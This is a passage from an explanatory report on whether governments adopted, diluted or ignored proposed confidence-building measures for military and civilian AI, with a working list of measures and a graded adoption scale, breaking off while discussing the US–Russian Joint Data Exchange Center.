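# Were proposed AI confidence-building measures ignored, or adopted in diluted form?

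## The claim that governments ignored AI confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that rival states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other without limiting their forces. The best-known CBMs are hotlines, and others include advance notice of military exercises and exchanges of information about weapons. Since about 2021, researchers, think tanks and AI companies have proposed CBMs for artificial intelligence, hoping to lower the risk that an AI system sets off a war no government wanted. A common view is that governments ignored most of these proposals.

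### Hotlines, notifications and what sets them apart

Confidence-building measures were in use before they had that name. *AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, dates their rise to the months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American and Soviet leaders accepted that war might come, but neither side wanted one to start except by deliberate decision. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that created a direct line between their leaders but removed no missiles from either arsenal. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the line consisted of a telegraph cable circuit and a radiotelegraph circuit, and that the two sides used it during the Arab–Israeli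 wars of 1967 and 1973.

In the second classic example, thirty-five states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to voluntarily notify one another of major military manoeuvres, exchange information about them and let observers attend. A government that knows about an exercise in advance has less reason to mistake it for an invasion. The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki text, twelve years after the hotline.

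Unlike confidence-building measures (CBMs), arms control agreements commit states to forgo developing, building, fielding or using certain weapons, and states often want a way to check that the other side has complied. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the latest American and Chinese commitments on AI as CBMs because they would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance of power, and they lack enforcement and verification.

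The boundary between confidence-building measures (CBMs) and arms control is not always clear. The 2021 CNAS paper includes inspections and limits on military operations as types of CBM. European states added verification in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and the 1999 Vienna Document capped how often a state could hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops. Such caps limit what an army does in a given year, but not its size.

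The line between CBMs and general statements of principle is blurrier, and it matters more here. In early 2020 the US Defense Department adopted principles under which its AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles gave rival states no hotline, notice or invitation. Puscas still counts national AI defence strategies as "incipient" CBMs because they can reassure other states that a military means to behave responsibly, but concedes that they open no channel between adversaries and leave unclear how governments would handle an incident. The CNAS paper also lists the promotion of norms as a CBM, but warns that principles lack credibility when a state's actions contradict them. Adoption therefore looks extensive if principles count as CBMs, and much less so if a CBM requires a working channel or a notice actually sent.

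### The dangers the measures address

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, distinguishes three ways AI could cause an unwanted conflict. In an accident, the system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, a leader or operator uses a system inappropriately and makes a crisis worse. In unintentional conflict, states lose the ability to signal clearly to one another because nobody can be sure how an algorithm will behave. If an autonomous vehicle fired on a neighbour's forces in a contested area, the neighbour could not tell whether the other government had ordered the attack, the software had followed its programming into a situation nobody had foreseen, or the vehicle had malfunctioned. Commanders may also lose control of escalation if machines fight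 faster than people can follow, and a vehicle without a radio link may go on fighting after politicians have agreed a ceasefire.

The proposed measures are meant for these moments of doubt. A direct line between the two militaries would let the neighbour ask what happened before deciding how to respond. Disclosing a system's known flaws in advance would also help. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that a government that blames a malfunction is easier to believe if it had already reported the fault. These measures help a rival interpret an AI system's behaviour, but do not make the system itself safer.

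### Who makes the claim, and in which version

None of the sources that come closest to claiming that the proposed measures were not adopted backs up that claim with a count of proposals. They make at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

The most sweeping version of this claim is that no government responded. Shoker and colleagues did not go that far in August 2023. They wrote that "most governments have not fully grappled with the implications of military AI", excepting the United Kingdom, and named an existing American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, as a place where governments could put confidence-building measures (CBMs). A year later Puscas found growing calls for CBMs but "no advanced conversations at the multilateral level" about what they should contain or whom they should involve.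 The bleakest wording is from 2026, when *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, likened advocacy in this field to "screaming into the void". It was discussing recommendations made in September 2025 by an expert commission attached to REAIM, the summit series on responsible military AI. Only some of these are CBMs, such as a permanent dialogue between states. Others are rules of conduct, such as a ban on AI ever authorising a nuclear strike.

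Read literally, the claim that governments ignored AI confidence-building measures is false, because in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation does not show whether anyone's proposal influenced them.

A more careful version of the claim is that governments responded, but only with words. In May 2025, Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* described a "chasm" between the principles that states have endorsed and their application to real systems. Romansky (2025) blames the breadth and pace of AI, the secrecy that rivalry encourages, and talks that get stuck on definitions. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reach a similar judgement about 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of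 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found that efforts grew in "breadth and depth" but that many conversations "remained at the exploratory stage", spent on terminology and lists of concerns. Refuting this version of the claim would take a measure in operation, such as a hotline that officials on both sides have tested and would answer, rather than another declaration.

Other writers single out the United States and China. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the two countries were, "at least for the moment", "increasingly detached" from one of the main international dialogues on military AI. Thirty-five countries had just endorsed the outcome document of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, down from about sixty at each of the two earlier summits. Their judgment carries some weight because Horowitz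 co-wrote the 2021 CNAS proposals and knows what they contained. But it concerns one forum, and a government can stay away from a summit while negotiating elsewhere.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, goes further and argues that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance "to a standstill". It says Washington sees no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement, while Beijing cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Both reasons are plausible and explain the absence of enforceable agreements. They explain much less about the absence of a hotline, which would not bind companies or require inspectors. If the two governments had also declined confidence-building measures, there would have to be another cause, perhaps distrust.

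There have also been developments since the gloomier assessments of early 2026. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that presidents Trump and Xi had finished their Washington summit "without a formal AI agreement". The next day, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. CBMs are rarely formal agreements, so the absence of one does not rule out a CBM.

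Finally, some reports describe governments that considered a text and rejected it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported on 6 February 2026, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that around a third of the countries at A Coruña agreed to the declaration, while the United States and China, the two largest military powers, stayed out. Bruun and colleagues record that in December 2025 the United States voted against two General Assembly resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI more broadly. It had voted for the autonomous weapons text a year earlier.

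These refusals do little to support the claim that governments *ignored* the proposals, since a government that votes against a text has noticed it. They are also poor evidence about CBMs in particular. The REAIM outcome documents mostly contain general commitments, such as using AI in line with the laws of war, and several delegates told reporters that strains between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Bruun and colleagues attributed the changed American vote to the new administration and wider tensions as well as objections to the text. A state could refuse for all these reasons and still want a specific CBM such as a hotline.

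### The case for modest progress

Some writers have also seen progress. In March 2024 Shoker and colleagues, four of the people behind the 2023 workshop proceedings, saw "a notable consensus in the chilliest international climate since the Cold War". They pointed to the American declaration, a Chinese governance initiative of October 2023, and Biden and Xi's agreement a month later to open a dialogue on AI. Romansky, despite writing of a chasm, also saw "noteworthy progress" in 2024. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in July 2026, argued that the major powers "are beginning to agree" on the most catastrophic risks.

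The most measured statement of this view came in November 2026 from Perry World House (2026), the global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It argues that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, which has already made "modest progress" in reducing nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. The centre notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. Progress on nuclear risk also doesn't show that governments took up proposals on other subjects, such as testing standards or the marking of autonomous vehicles. Horowitz, who directs the centre, co-wrote the February complaint about detached great powers, but the two judgements are compatible because a summit can lose signatories while bilateral talks gain ground.

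Perry World House also answers the argument that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. It argues that the speed that matters for risk reduction is how quickly militaries can absorb the technology, and that they absorb it slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years. That weakens one excuse for the lack of formal commitments.

Optimists and pessimists often judge the same events against different expectations, and the history of CBMs gives a rough idea of what to expect. A CNAS (2024) study of measures for autonomous and uncrewed systems found that successful CBMs "have been rare in practice". Even under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has an established system of annual declarations, states submit their forms rarely and inconsistently, Puscas reports. The United States and the Soviet Union took five years, from 1967 to 1972, to negotiate their agreement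 on preventing incidents at sea. About the same time has passed since the first AI proposals in this wave, so a lack of adopted measures in 2026 would not by itself show that governments had dismissed the proposals.

CBMs appeal to governments because they are not legally binding, they need no vote in the US Congress, and a state can drop them in protest at a rival's behaviour. Shoker and colleagues rightly list these features as advantages. But the same features make it more significant when a government refuses a CBM and less impressive when it accepts one. Any judgement of governments' record therefore depends on how much credit a voluntary promise deserves.

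### What a judge of the claim has to do

Judging whether governments ignored most proposed AI confidence-building measures first requires choosing which proposals to count. They range from crisis hotlines to watermarks on AI-generated content, and including enough trivial or vague ones could produce almost any percentage. It also requires a scale of adoption that separates a passing mention from a measure in use, and a way to record what a proposal lost between its publication and the text that governments accepted.

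With those tools, the cases can be graded one at a time: the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, the US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, the UN resolutions, the US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026, and the measures that companies and national legislatures took up on their own. A match between proposal and policy proves little about influence, because governments may have reached the same idea independently, so grading must also consider what caused each commitment. The cases should be counted only after that, under both a strict and a lenient rule, because a majority that appears under only one of them reflects the choice of rule more than what governments did.

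## Choosing which proposals to count

The main proposals come from five sources published between 2021 and 2025, whose authors wrote for different readers and did not all define "measure" the same way.

### The main lists

Horowitz and Scharre wrote the most detailed list of military measures, which CNAS published on 12 January 2021. Its thirteen measures are all addressed to states. Four are general: promoting norms, Track II dialogues (talks between unofficial experts from rival countries), direct talks between militaries, and a written code of conduct. Seven respond to the unreliability of AI systems: public emphasis on testing, openness about test procedures, international testing standards, shared civilian research on AI safety, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas closed to autonomous systems. Two concern nuclear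 weapons: human control over launch decisions, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines, bombers or other platforms that return to base.

Horowitz and Scharre offered these as preliminary ideas for research and said they were not advocating any of them. They also described drawbacks. A rival might trust a marking but misread it, which could be as dangerous as having no marking. The areas that most need to be closed to autonomous systems are often disputed between states, and a government may fear that staying out weakens its claim. A government that left its drones unmarked may therefore have shared these reservations rather than ignored the proposal.

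About seven weeks later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised the US government. Congress had set up the commission in 2018 under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. A chapter of its 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, has four headings: continue rigorous testing, discuss risks with competitors, develop international standards of practice, and limit specific applications, such as the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. The commission ruled out American adherence to any binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

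The workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab produced a different kind of list in August 2023. It dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker and colleagues name six measures in their abstract:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results
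- content provenance and watermarks, which help people trace where a piece of media came from
- collaborative red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and table-top exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

They addressed these measures to AI companies as well as governments, and their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Outside their main list, they suggested that states publish their procedures for testing and approving AI systems, without disclosing the systems themselves.

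The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached its list in stages. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper*, which carries a 2022 copyright date, laid out a research plan but no list of its own, and a paper of October 2023 mapped the risks. In 2024 Puscas put ten measures to government delegates from every UN regional group:

- national AI strategies
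- common definitions and standards for AI safety
- legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons
- talks between militaries
- civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity
- joint declarations on particular high-risk uses
- a code of conduct for autonomous weapons
- shared testing practices
- efforts against proliferation and deliberate misuse
- a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI

Puscas attached sixteen options for carrying them out, called the list "food for thought", and stressed that it was not prescriptive.

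Romansky (2025) drew four lessons for talks on military AI from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on civilian AI. Romansky advised negotiators to turn principles into practice, focus on risks, involve companies and experts as well as states, and create an oversight body. None of these belongs in a count of CBMs. The first three are advice on how to conduct talks, and the oversight body could help run CBMs such as outside audits but is not one itself.

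### Where the lists overlap

The other four lists have 33 entries between them, but many repeat the same ideas. CNAS, NSCAI and Puscas all proposed talks about AI risks between rival governments or their militaries, as well as common standards.

The same proposal can appear in several papers, as Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement did. They modelled it on the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, with rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near a rival's forces. Puscas reproduced the idea in a box in the framing paper, Shoker and colleagues quoted it in their discussion of incident sharing, and Puscas's 2024 code of conduct for autonomous weapons could also contain "rules of the road". If each appearance counted separately, a single decision by governments would count as several successes or failures.

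This repetition is weak evidence of independent demand, because the authors knew one another's work. Two CNAS researchers co-authored the workshop proceedings. When Scharre introduced a CNAS (2021) panel on 5 March, days after NSCAI reported, he mentioned the January paper alongside the commission's chapter as exploring some of the same issues.

Some of the merged entries match only in part. Horowitz and Scharre mentioned a hotline as a possible component of their incidents agreement, whereas the workshop listed crisis hotlines separately. The table below gives the hotline its own row, so the incidents agreement covers only rules of behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted scientists from different countries to do safety research together, whereas under one of Puscas's options, each state would only support its own researchers. The table uses the more demanding international version.

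This report omits six of the 33 entries, for reasons given below, and merges the other 27 into 18 measures. The resulting working list is a counting tool that none of the source authors drew up.

| No. | Measure | Field | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis hotline that covers AI incidents | Between states | Shoker and colleagues; CNAS |
| 2 | Regular official or military talks on AI risks | Between states | CNAS; NSCAI; Puscas |
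| 3 | Rules of behaviour for autonomous systems that meet a rival's forces | Between states | CNAS; Puscas |
| 4 | Markings or signals that show a system's autonomy | Between states | CNAS |
| 5 | Areas closed to autonomous systems | Between states | CNAS |
| 6 | Written code or joint declaration on military AI | Between states | CNAS; Puscas |
| 7 | Human control over nuclear launch decisions | Between states | CNAS; NSCAI |
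| 8 | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed, recoverable platforms | Between states | CNAS |
| 9 | Publication of procedures for testing military AI | Between states | CNAS; Shoker and colleagues; Puscas |
| 10 | International standards for testing and safety | Between states | CNAS; NSCAI; Puscas |
| 11 | Publication of methods for legal review of AI weapons | Between states | Puscas |
| 12 | UN expert group on AI confidence-building measures | Between states | Puscas |
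| 13 | International civilian research on AI safety | Civilian AI | CNAS; Puscas |
| 14 | Sharing of information about AI incidents | Civilian AI | Shoker and colleagues; Puscas |
| 15 | Model and system cards | Civilian AI | Shoker and colleagues |
| 16 | Content provenance and watermarks | Civilian AI | Shoker and colleagues |
| 17 | Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Civilian AI | Shoker and colleagues |
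| 18 | Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Civilian AI | Shoker and colleagues |

The list is a sample of expert proposals. It omits the REAIM expert commission's recommendations from September 2025, which mix CBMs with rules of conduct. It also omits proposals published in September 2026, which governments had almost no time to consider before that month's US–China announcements.

### Military or civilian AI, governments or companies

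Counting only military measures would stay closest to the history of CBMs, which grew out of dealings between governments and their armed forces. Puscas's framing paper kept to military uses for this project, but the 2024 study widened the scope to international security. Shoker and colleagues give a good reason for the wider scope. Foundation models are not weapons, so UN talks on particular weapons largely leave them out, yet these models can still make a crisis worse. In March 2022, for example, a fake video circulated that appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.

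The working list therefore includes both kinds and labels them, so the twelve measures between states can also be counted separately. The choice affects the result because companies develop most foundation models, and a government may have little to do with whether a model has a system card.

A company's action cannot refute the claim that governments ignored the proposals. But Shoker and colleagues wrote that either AI labs or governments could implement their measures, so leaving out companies would ignore one of the two groups they addressed. The working list keeps these measures, but companies' practice has to be recorded separately from that of governments.

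System cards show why the separation matters. OpenAI published its GPT-4 card in March 2023, five months before the workshop proceedings appeared, and the card describes a commercial product. Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for defence uses to also cover the risk of operators relying too heavily on a system, so that outsiders could understand an accident. Only a card about a military system would help rival states understand each other's accidents. Shoker and colleagues concede that a rival would struggle to verify even that card, and might suspect its publisher of exaggerating or hiding what the system can do.

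Watermarks raise a similar problem. Shoker and colleagues suggested that states could commit, even unilaterally, to using them in their diplomacy and security work, whereas companies may label AI images to protect consumers. A national law on labelling advertisements would meet the wording of the proposal but do little to help a foreign ministry check whether a video of a leader is genuine.

### One measure or several

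Shoker and colleagues list six measures in their abstract and seven in their introduction, because the abstract combines red teaming and table-top exercises into one item. A government that had only held a table-top exercise with a rival would have adopted one of the seven measures, or 14 per cent. On the six-item list, it would have adopted one measure, or 17 per cent, if either part of the combined item is enough, and none if both are required. Splitting the item would raise the total in the working list from eighteen to nineteen.

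Counting each option in a compound measure separately makes little difference for one item, but the effect grows when a list contains many such measures. Puscas's ten measures become sixteen. National AI strategies then make up two of sixteen entries instead of one of ten, so their weight rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The UN expert group has only one option, so its weight falls from 10 to about 6 per cent.

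This would favour the easier proposal. At a workshop in May 2024, Puscas asked delegates to score the options for political acceptability from 1 to 4. The two options for national strategies scored highest, at 3.7 and 3.6, and the expert group scored lowest, at 2.5. The delegates were not a representative sample of the UN's members, but the ranking is plausible, since a government can write a strategy without any other state's consent.

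Splitting a measure into separate entries can be useful because governments may like only part of it. On common safety standards, delegates gave exchanges between national experts 3.1 for acceptability and a new international forum 2.8, a difference that a single entry would hide. The working list still keeps most measures as their authors grouped them, because otherwise an idea would count for more simply because a document divided it into more sub-points. When governments accept only part of a proposal, the loss of the rest can be recorded as dilution.

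### Measures that almost anything satisfies

It is hard to judge whether a vague proposal such as "promoting norms" was adopted. Horowitz and Scharre cited the US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles as an early example, so at least one government had carried out the measure before they proposed it. Almost any later speech about responsible AI would also qualify.

Five other entries are left out for similar reasons:

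- Track II dialogues were already under way in 2021, by Horowitz and Scharre's own account, and their participants are not government officials.
- Public emphasis on testing requires only a statement by a national leader.
- NSCAI's advice to "continue" rigorous testing describes what the United States was already supposed to be doing.
- A national AI strategy can say almost anything and requires no contact with a rival.
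- Puscas's measure against proliferation and misuse can be met by raising awareness of AI risks in other UN bodies.

Leaving these entries out makes adoption look rarer. Suppose governments had adopted five of the eighteen measures, or 28 per cent. Adding six entries that nearly every government already satisfies would make it eleven of twenty-four, or 46 per cent, although no government had done anything more. The lower figure is more informative because nearly every government satisfies the extra six whether or not it responded to the proposals.

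Taking a broader view of CBMs, Romansky suggests that the mere existence of eight international initiatives on military AI and autonomous weapons can count as a kind of CBM, since their meetings let states talk to each other. Meetings can build some trust, but if attending one is enough, then by definition no government that sent a delegation could have ignored the proposals, whatever the delegations agreed. Explicit emphasis on exchanges of practice is a much more demanding test, and Romansky found it in only three of the eight.

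A code of conduct (number 6) is harder to classify. Horowitz and Scharre allowed it to contain anything from detailed rules to general statements about responsible use, and they warned that a broad text without specifics might weaken momentum for wider cooperation. The proposal stays on the working list because anyone can check whether a text exists and which states endorsed it. It is also the proposal closest to the declarations that dozens of governments later endorsed, so removing it would bias the count towards non-adoption.

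The ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms (number 8) is precise, but a state could comply with it by doing nothing. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no nuclear power that deployed such a platform in 2021. Human control over nuclear launch decisions (number 7) has the same problem, since the two researchers expected most states to sign only if the commitment already matched their practice. For both measures, adoption has to mean a public commitment, because a rival learns little from an unannounced restraint.

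## Telling adoption from mention, dilution and disuse

A government can praise the idea of a hotline in a speech, sign a declaration that promises one, or install the line and then decline to answer it. A yes-or-no count doesn't fit any of these cases well, so the scale below for grading the eighteen measures on the working list has more steps. It is only for this comparison, and no government uses it.

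### Six stages and three marks

Grades run from 0 to 5 and rest on what governments have published or said on the record.

| Stage | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trace | No official text or statement contains the idea. |
| 1 | Mentioned | An official text or speech raises the idea but commits nobody to it. |
| 2 | Endorsed | A government publicly commits itself to the measure, in however general terms. |
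| 3 | Specified | A text names who does what, and when. |
| 4 | Operating | Officials have begun: they have named contacts, exchanged reports or held drills. |
| 5 | Used | Governments have relied on the measure in an incident, or they meet regularly to review how it works. |

A foreign minister who says a hotline for AI incidents is worth studying has mentioned it. Two presidents who announce that their countries will set one up have endorsed it. The hotline reaches stage 3 when a text specifies the offices at each end and the kinds of incident that require a call, and stage 4 when officers have tested the line. It reaches stage 5 when somebody has called about a real incident and got an answer, as happened with the Moscow–Washington hotline.

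Stages 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, because diplomatic language often sounds more exact than it is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane et al., 2000) notes that many agreements call on states to "negotiate" or "consult" without specifying a procedure, and that some provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. This suggests keeping a measure at stage 2 if a rival government could not tell from the text whether the other side had broken its promise.

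A measure is assigned the highest stage whose test the evidence meets, even if governments skipped a lower one. For example, two navies could run a phone line for years without issuing any declaration about it. The stage applies to particular governments at a particular date. If thirty states exchange reports and two great powers do not, the measure is at stage 4 for the thirty only.

Promises of restraint, such as not putting nuclear weapons on drones, don't fit the upper stages well because states can't practice them in drills. For the two nuclear measures on the list, stage 3 requires a text that defines which decisions or weapons the promise covers, and stage 4 requires something a rival can see, such as published launch rules or a briefing between officials.

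Three marks go beside a grade where the number alone would mislead:

- **Refused:** a government considered the measure and turned it down, for instance by voting against it, as the United States did with two General Assembly resolutions in December 2025. Silence earns only a 0.
- **One-sided:** only one party reports a commitment that is supposed to bind two. After a summit each government usually publishes its own readout, a summary that the other side need not have agreed, and a promise in one readout may not appear in the other.
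- **Lapsed:** the parties stopped acting on a measure, or stopped working towards it, without formally ending it. It keeps the highest stage it reached, so that a hotline which worked for ten years does not look the same as one that nobody built.

### Counting what governments dropped

The stages show how far governments went with a measure, but not how much of the original proposal they kept. Dilution needs a number of its own. A proposal has separable elements, such as who must act, what the measure covers and how anyone checks. The share that survives in the text or practice that governments accepted is

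r = elements kept ÷ elements proposed

An r of 1 means that governments kept everything, and a low r means heavy dilution.

Suppose a think tank proposes a crisis line with five elements. It connects two defence ministries, it covers accidents with autonomous weapons, a duty officer answers at any hour, each side reports an accident within a day, and the two sides test the line every year. The governments then announce that their defence ministries will "maintain communication" about accidents with autonomous weapons. This keeps the connection and the subject but drops the other three elements, so r = 2/5, or 0.4. The measure is at stage 2.

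The grader has to list the elements from the proposal's own wording before reading what governments agreed, because afterwards it is easy to remember only the elements that survived. An element counts as kept if the accepted version would require the same conduct, so a promise to report accidents "as appropriate" does not preserve a one-day deadline. Anything that governments add leaves r unchanged. At stages 0 and 1, r cannot be calculated because governments have not accepted anything yet.

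This measure is coarse. With five elements, one doubtful phrase moves r by 0.2. The formula also weights every element equally, although a duty officer who answers at night surely matters more than a yearly test. The measure can distinguish a proposal that governments adopted almost in full from one they stripped of most of its substance, but small differences in r mean nothing.

Multiplying r by the stage does not give a valid score for ranking the measures, because the stages only have an order. Nothing shows that the distance from a mention to an endorsement equals the distance from a drill to a real call. If two governments endorse a proposal whole and then do nothing (stage 2, r = 1), while two others set up a bare hotline and use it in a crisis (stage 5, r = 0.4), both measures score 2.0. If the stages were numbered from 1 to 6, which would be just as reasonable, the unused proposal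 would score 3.0 and the hotline 2.4.

Governments may also accept dilution to get a measure working at all. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, send in yearly returns on matters such as high-security laboratories and disease outbreaks. CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, explained in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) that shorter forms would take less effort but might be less valuable, while longer forms might reduce the number of returns. Japan has promoted a compromise under which a state begins with only the forms it can fill in. A score that combined the number of returns with their content would hide this trade-off. In legal scholarship, *The Concept of International Delegation* similarly notes that precision can indicate a high level of legalisation but a low level of delegation.

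### What the scale borrows from earlier research

Abbott and four other scholars of law and politics describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds a state, precision is how clearly its rules define the required conduct, and delegation is how much authority states give to third parties such as courts. Each can vary independently. The Helsinki text of 1975, for example, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, but was moderately precise. CBMs are seldom binding and seldom give third parties any power, so obligation and delegation hardly distinguish one CBM from another. Stage 3 is therefore based on precision, which does distinguish them.

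Governments often leave a text imprecise on purpose. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states often prefer softer commitments, with less precision and weaker obligations, to hard law. A cluster of AI measures at stage 2 would therefore be neither surprising nor accidental.

The scale departs from this work by including practice, at stages 4 and 5, as well as text. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance. Combining text and compliance would be a mistake in a study of trade law, but a hotline exists so that someone will answer it, and a text about one is only a step towards that. Abbott and colleagues also warned readers not to treat their ranking of agreements as a strict ordering. The same caution applies here, so a code of conduct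 at stage 3 is not necessarily worth less than a poorly run exchange of reports at stage 4.

Even a measure in full operation may have changed very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the local orchestras. She counts few mistakes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to make, so a good record of compliance may only show that they promised little. By the "depth" of an agreement, Downs and colleagues mean how much it changes states' behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if they had never signed it.

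One argument about treaties is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In a model of a tariff treaty, two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of much more than 37 per cent. Confidence-building measures come with no enforcement, so on this reasoning governments will accept only those that require little of them.

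The argument fits some AI measures better than others. In the model, every country gains by cheating on tariffs, but few governments would gain by cheating on a hotline, since in a crisis both sides usually want to be able to reach each other. Markings on autonomous vehicles are closer to the tariff case, because a military could gain from a false marking. No stage measures depth, because that would require guessing what governments would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing as a rough substitute for that guess, and the same comparison is possible for AI. If a military already did what its government promised, the measure keeps its grade even though the promise changed nothing.

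Sociologists call a related problem "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a policy on paper and does something else in practice. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, a statistical study of government repression from 1976 to 1999, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) concluded that governments often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing. Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty, on discrimination against women, in 1982, when observers were reporting political murders there. The scale separates endorsement from operation to help identify paper promises of this kind.

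*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes a second gap, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does not serve its purpose. An AI hotline could have this gap if the officer who answered it every week had no access to the people running the weapons. Drills would put the hotline at stage 4, and only an incident or a frank review would expose the gap.

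A stalled measure does not prove bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that gaps between policy and practice could be intentional or emerge when nobody coordinated the response. Governments differ from companies, but their ministries also fail to coordinate. The grade therefore records what governments did, not their motives.

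### Objections

Some critics will find the scale unfair to young norms, which often begin as vague language. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and binding covenants followed. The 1985 ozone convention contained mostly general commitments, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui themselves found that empty promises can do some good, because campaigners use them to press governments for better conduct.

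A low grade is compatible with all of this, because it describes a measure on one date and does not predict how it will develop. The ozone convention would have earned a 2 in 1985, and the protocol that followed it in 1987 would have earned a higher grade. But vague commitments do not always become firmer. Abbott and colleagues report that the rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalisation, and that legalisation seems to have declined when countries moved from fixed to floating exchange rates. Campaigners also may not be able to do for military AI what they did for human rights, because abuses in prisons have witnesses, whereas outsiders can rarely see what software a command centre runs.

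Another objection is that precise rules do not always constrain people more than vague ones. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A sign saying "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would change nothing. This is a good argument against equating precision with effect, and one reason depth has to stay separate from stage. But a government that promises to act "responsibly" may well behave better and still leave its rival unsure what to expect.

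Regular review is enough for a measure to reach stage 5, because a hotline cannot help in an incident if none occurs, and requiring an incident could seem to reward bad luck.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because two militaries might keep a channel private and the scale would then rate it too low. Such errors make adoption look rarer than it is, which favours the claim that governments ignored the proposals. Graders may also disagree about how to rate the same public text, which would make the count less reliable.

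### Trying the scale on older measures

Four measures from outside AI test whether the stages separate success from failure. Only the stages apply to them, because calculating dilution requires a published proposal to compare with the result.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reaches stage 5. Puscas describes it as restricting American and Soviet military activities in international waters, with specific provisions on notice of naval exercises, so it was well specified. The two navies then met regularly to review recent incidents for most of the remaining Cold War. The review route to stage 5 suits this case because much of the agreement's success lay in collisions that did not happen.

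Washington and Moscow also agreed to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center, but it never opened. American and Russian officers were to sit together near Moscow and monitor missile launches around the world, in order to "minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning", according to the June 2000 text in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000). The two countries had already run a successful trial, a joint venture for the Year 2000 computer changeover, as Nextgov (2000) reported in *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center*. The centre was also to hold both countries' advance notices of launches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*. In December 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum with more detail on how the notices would work, according to the Clinton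 Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings*.

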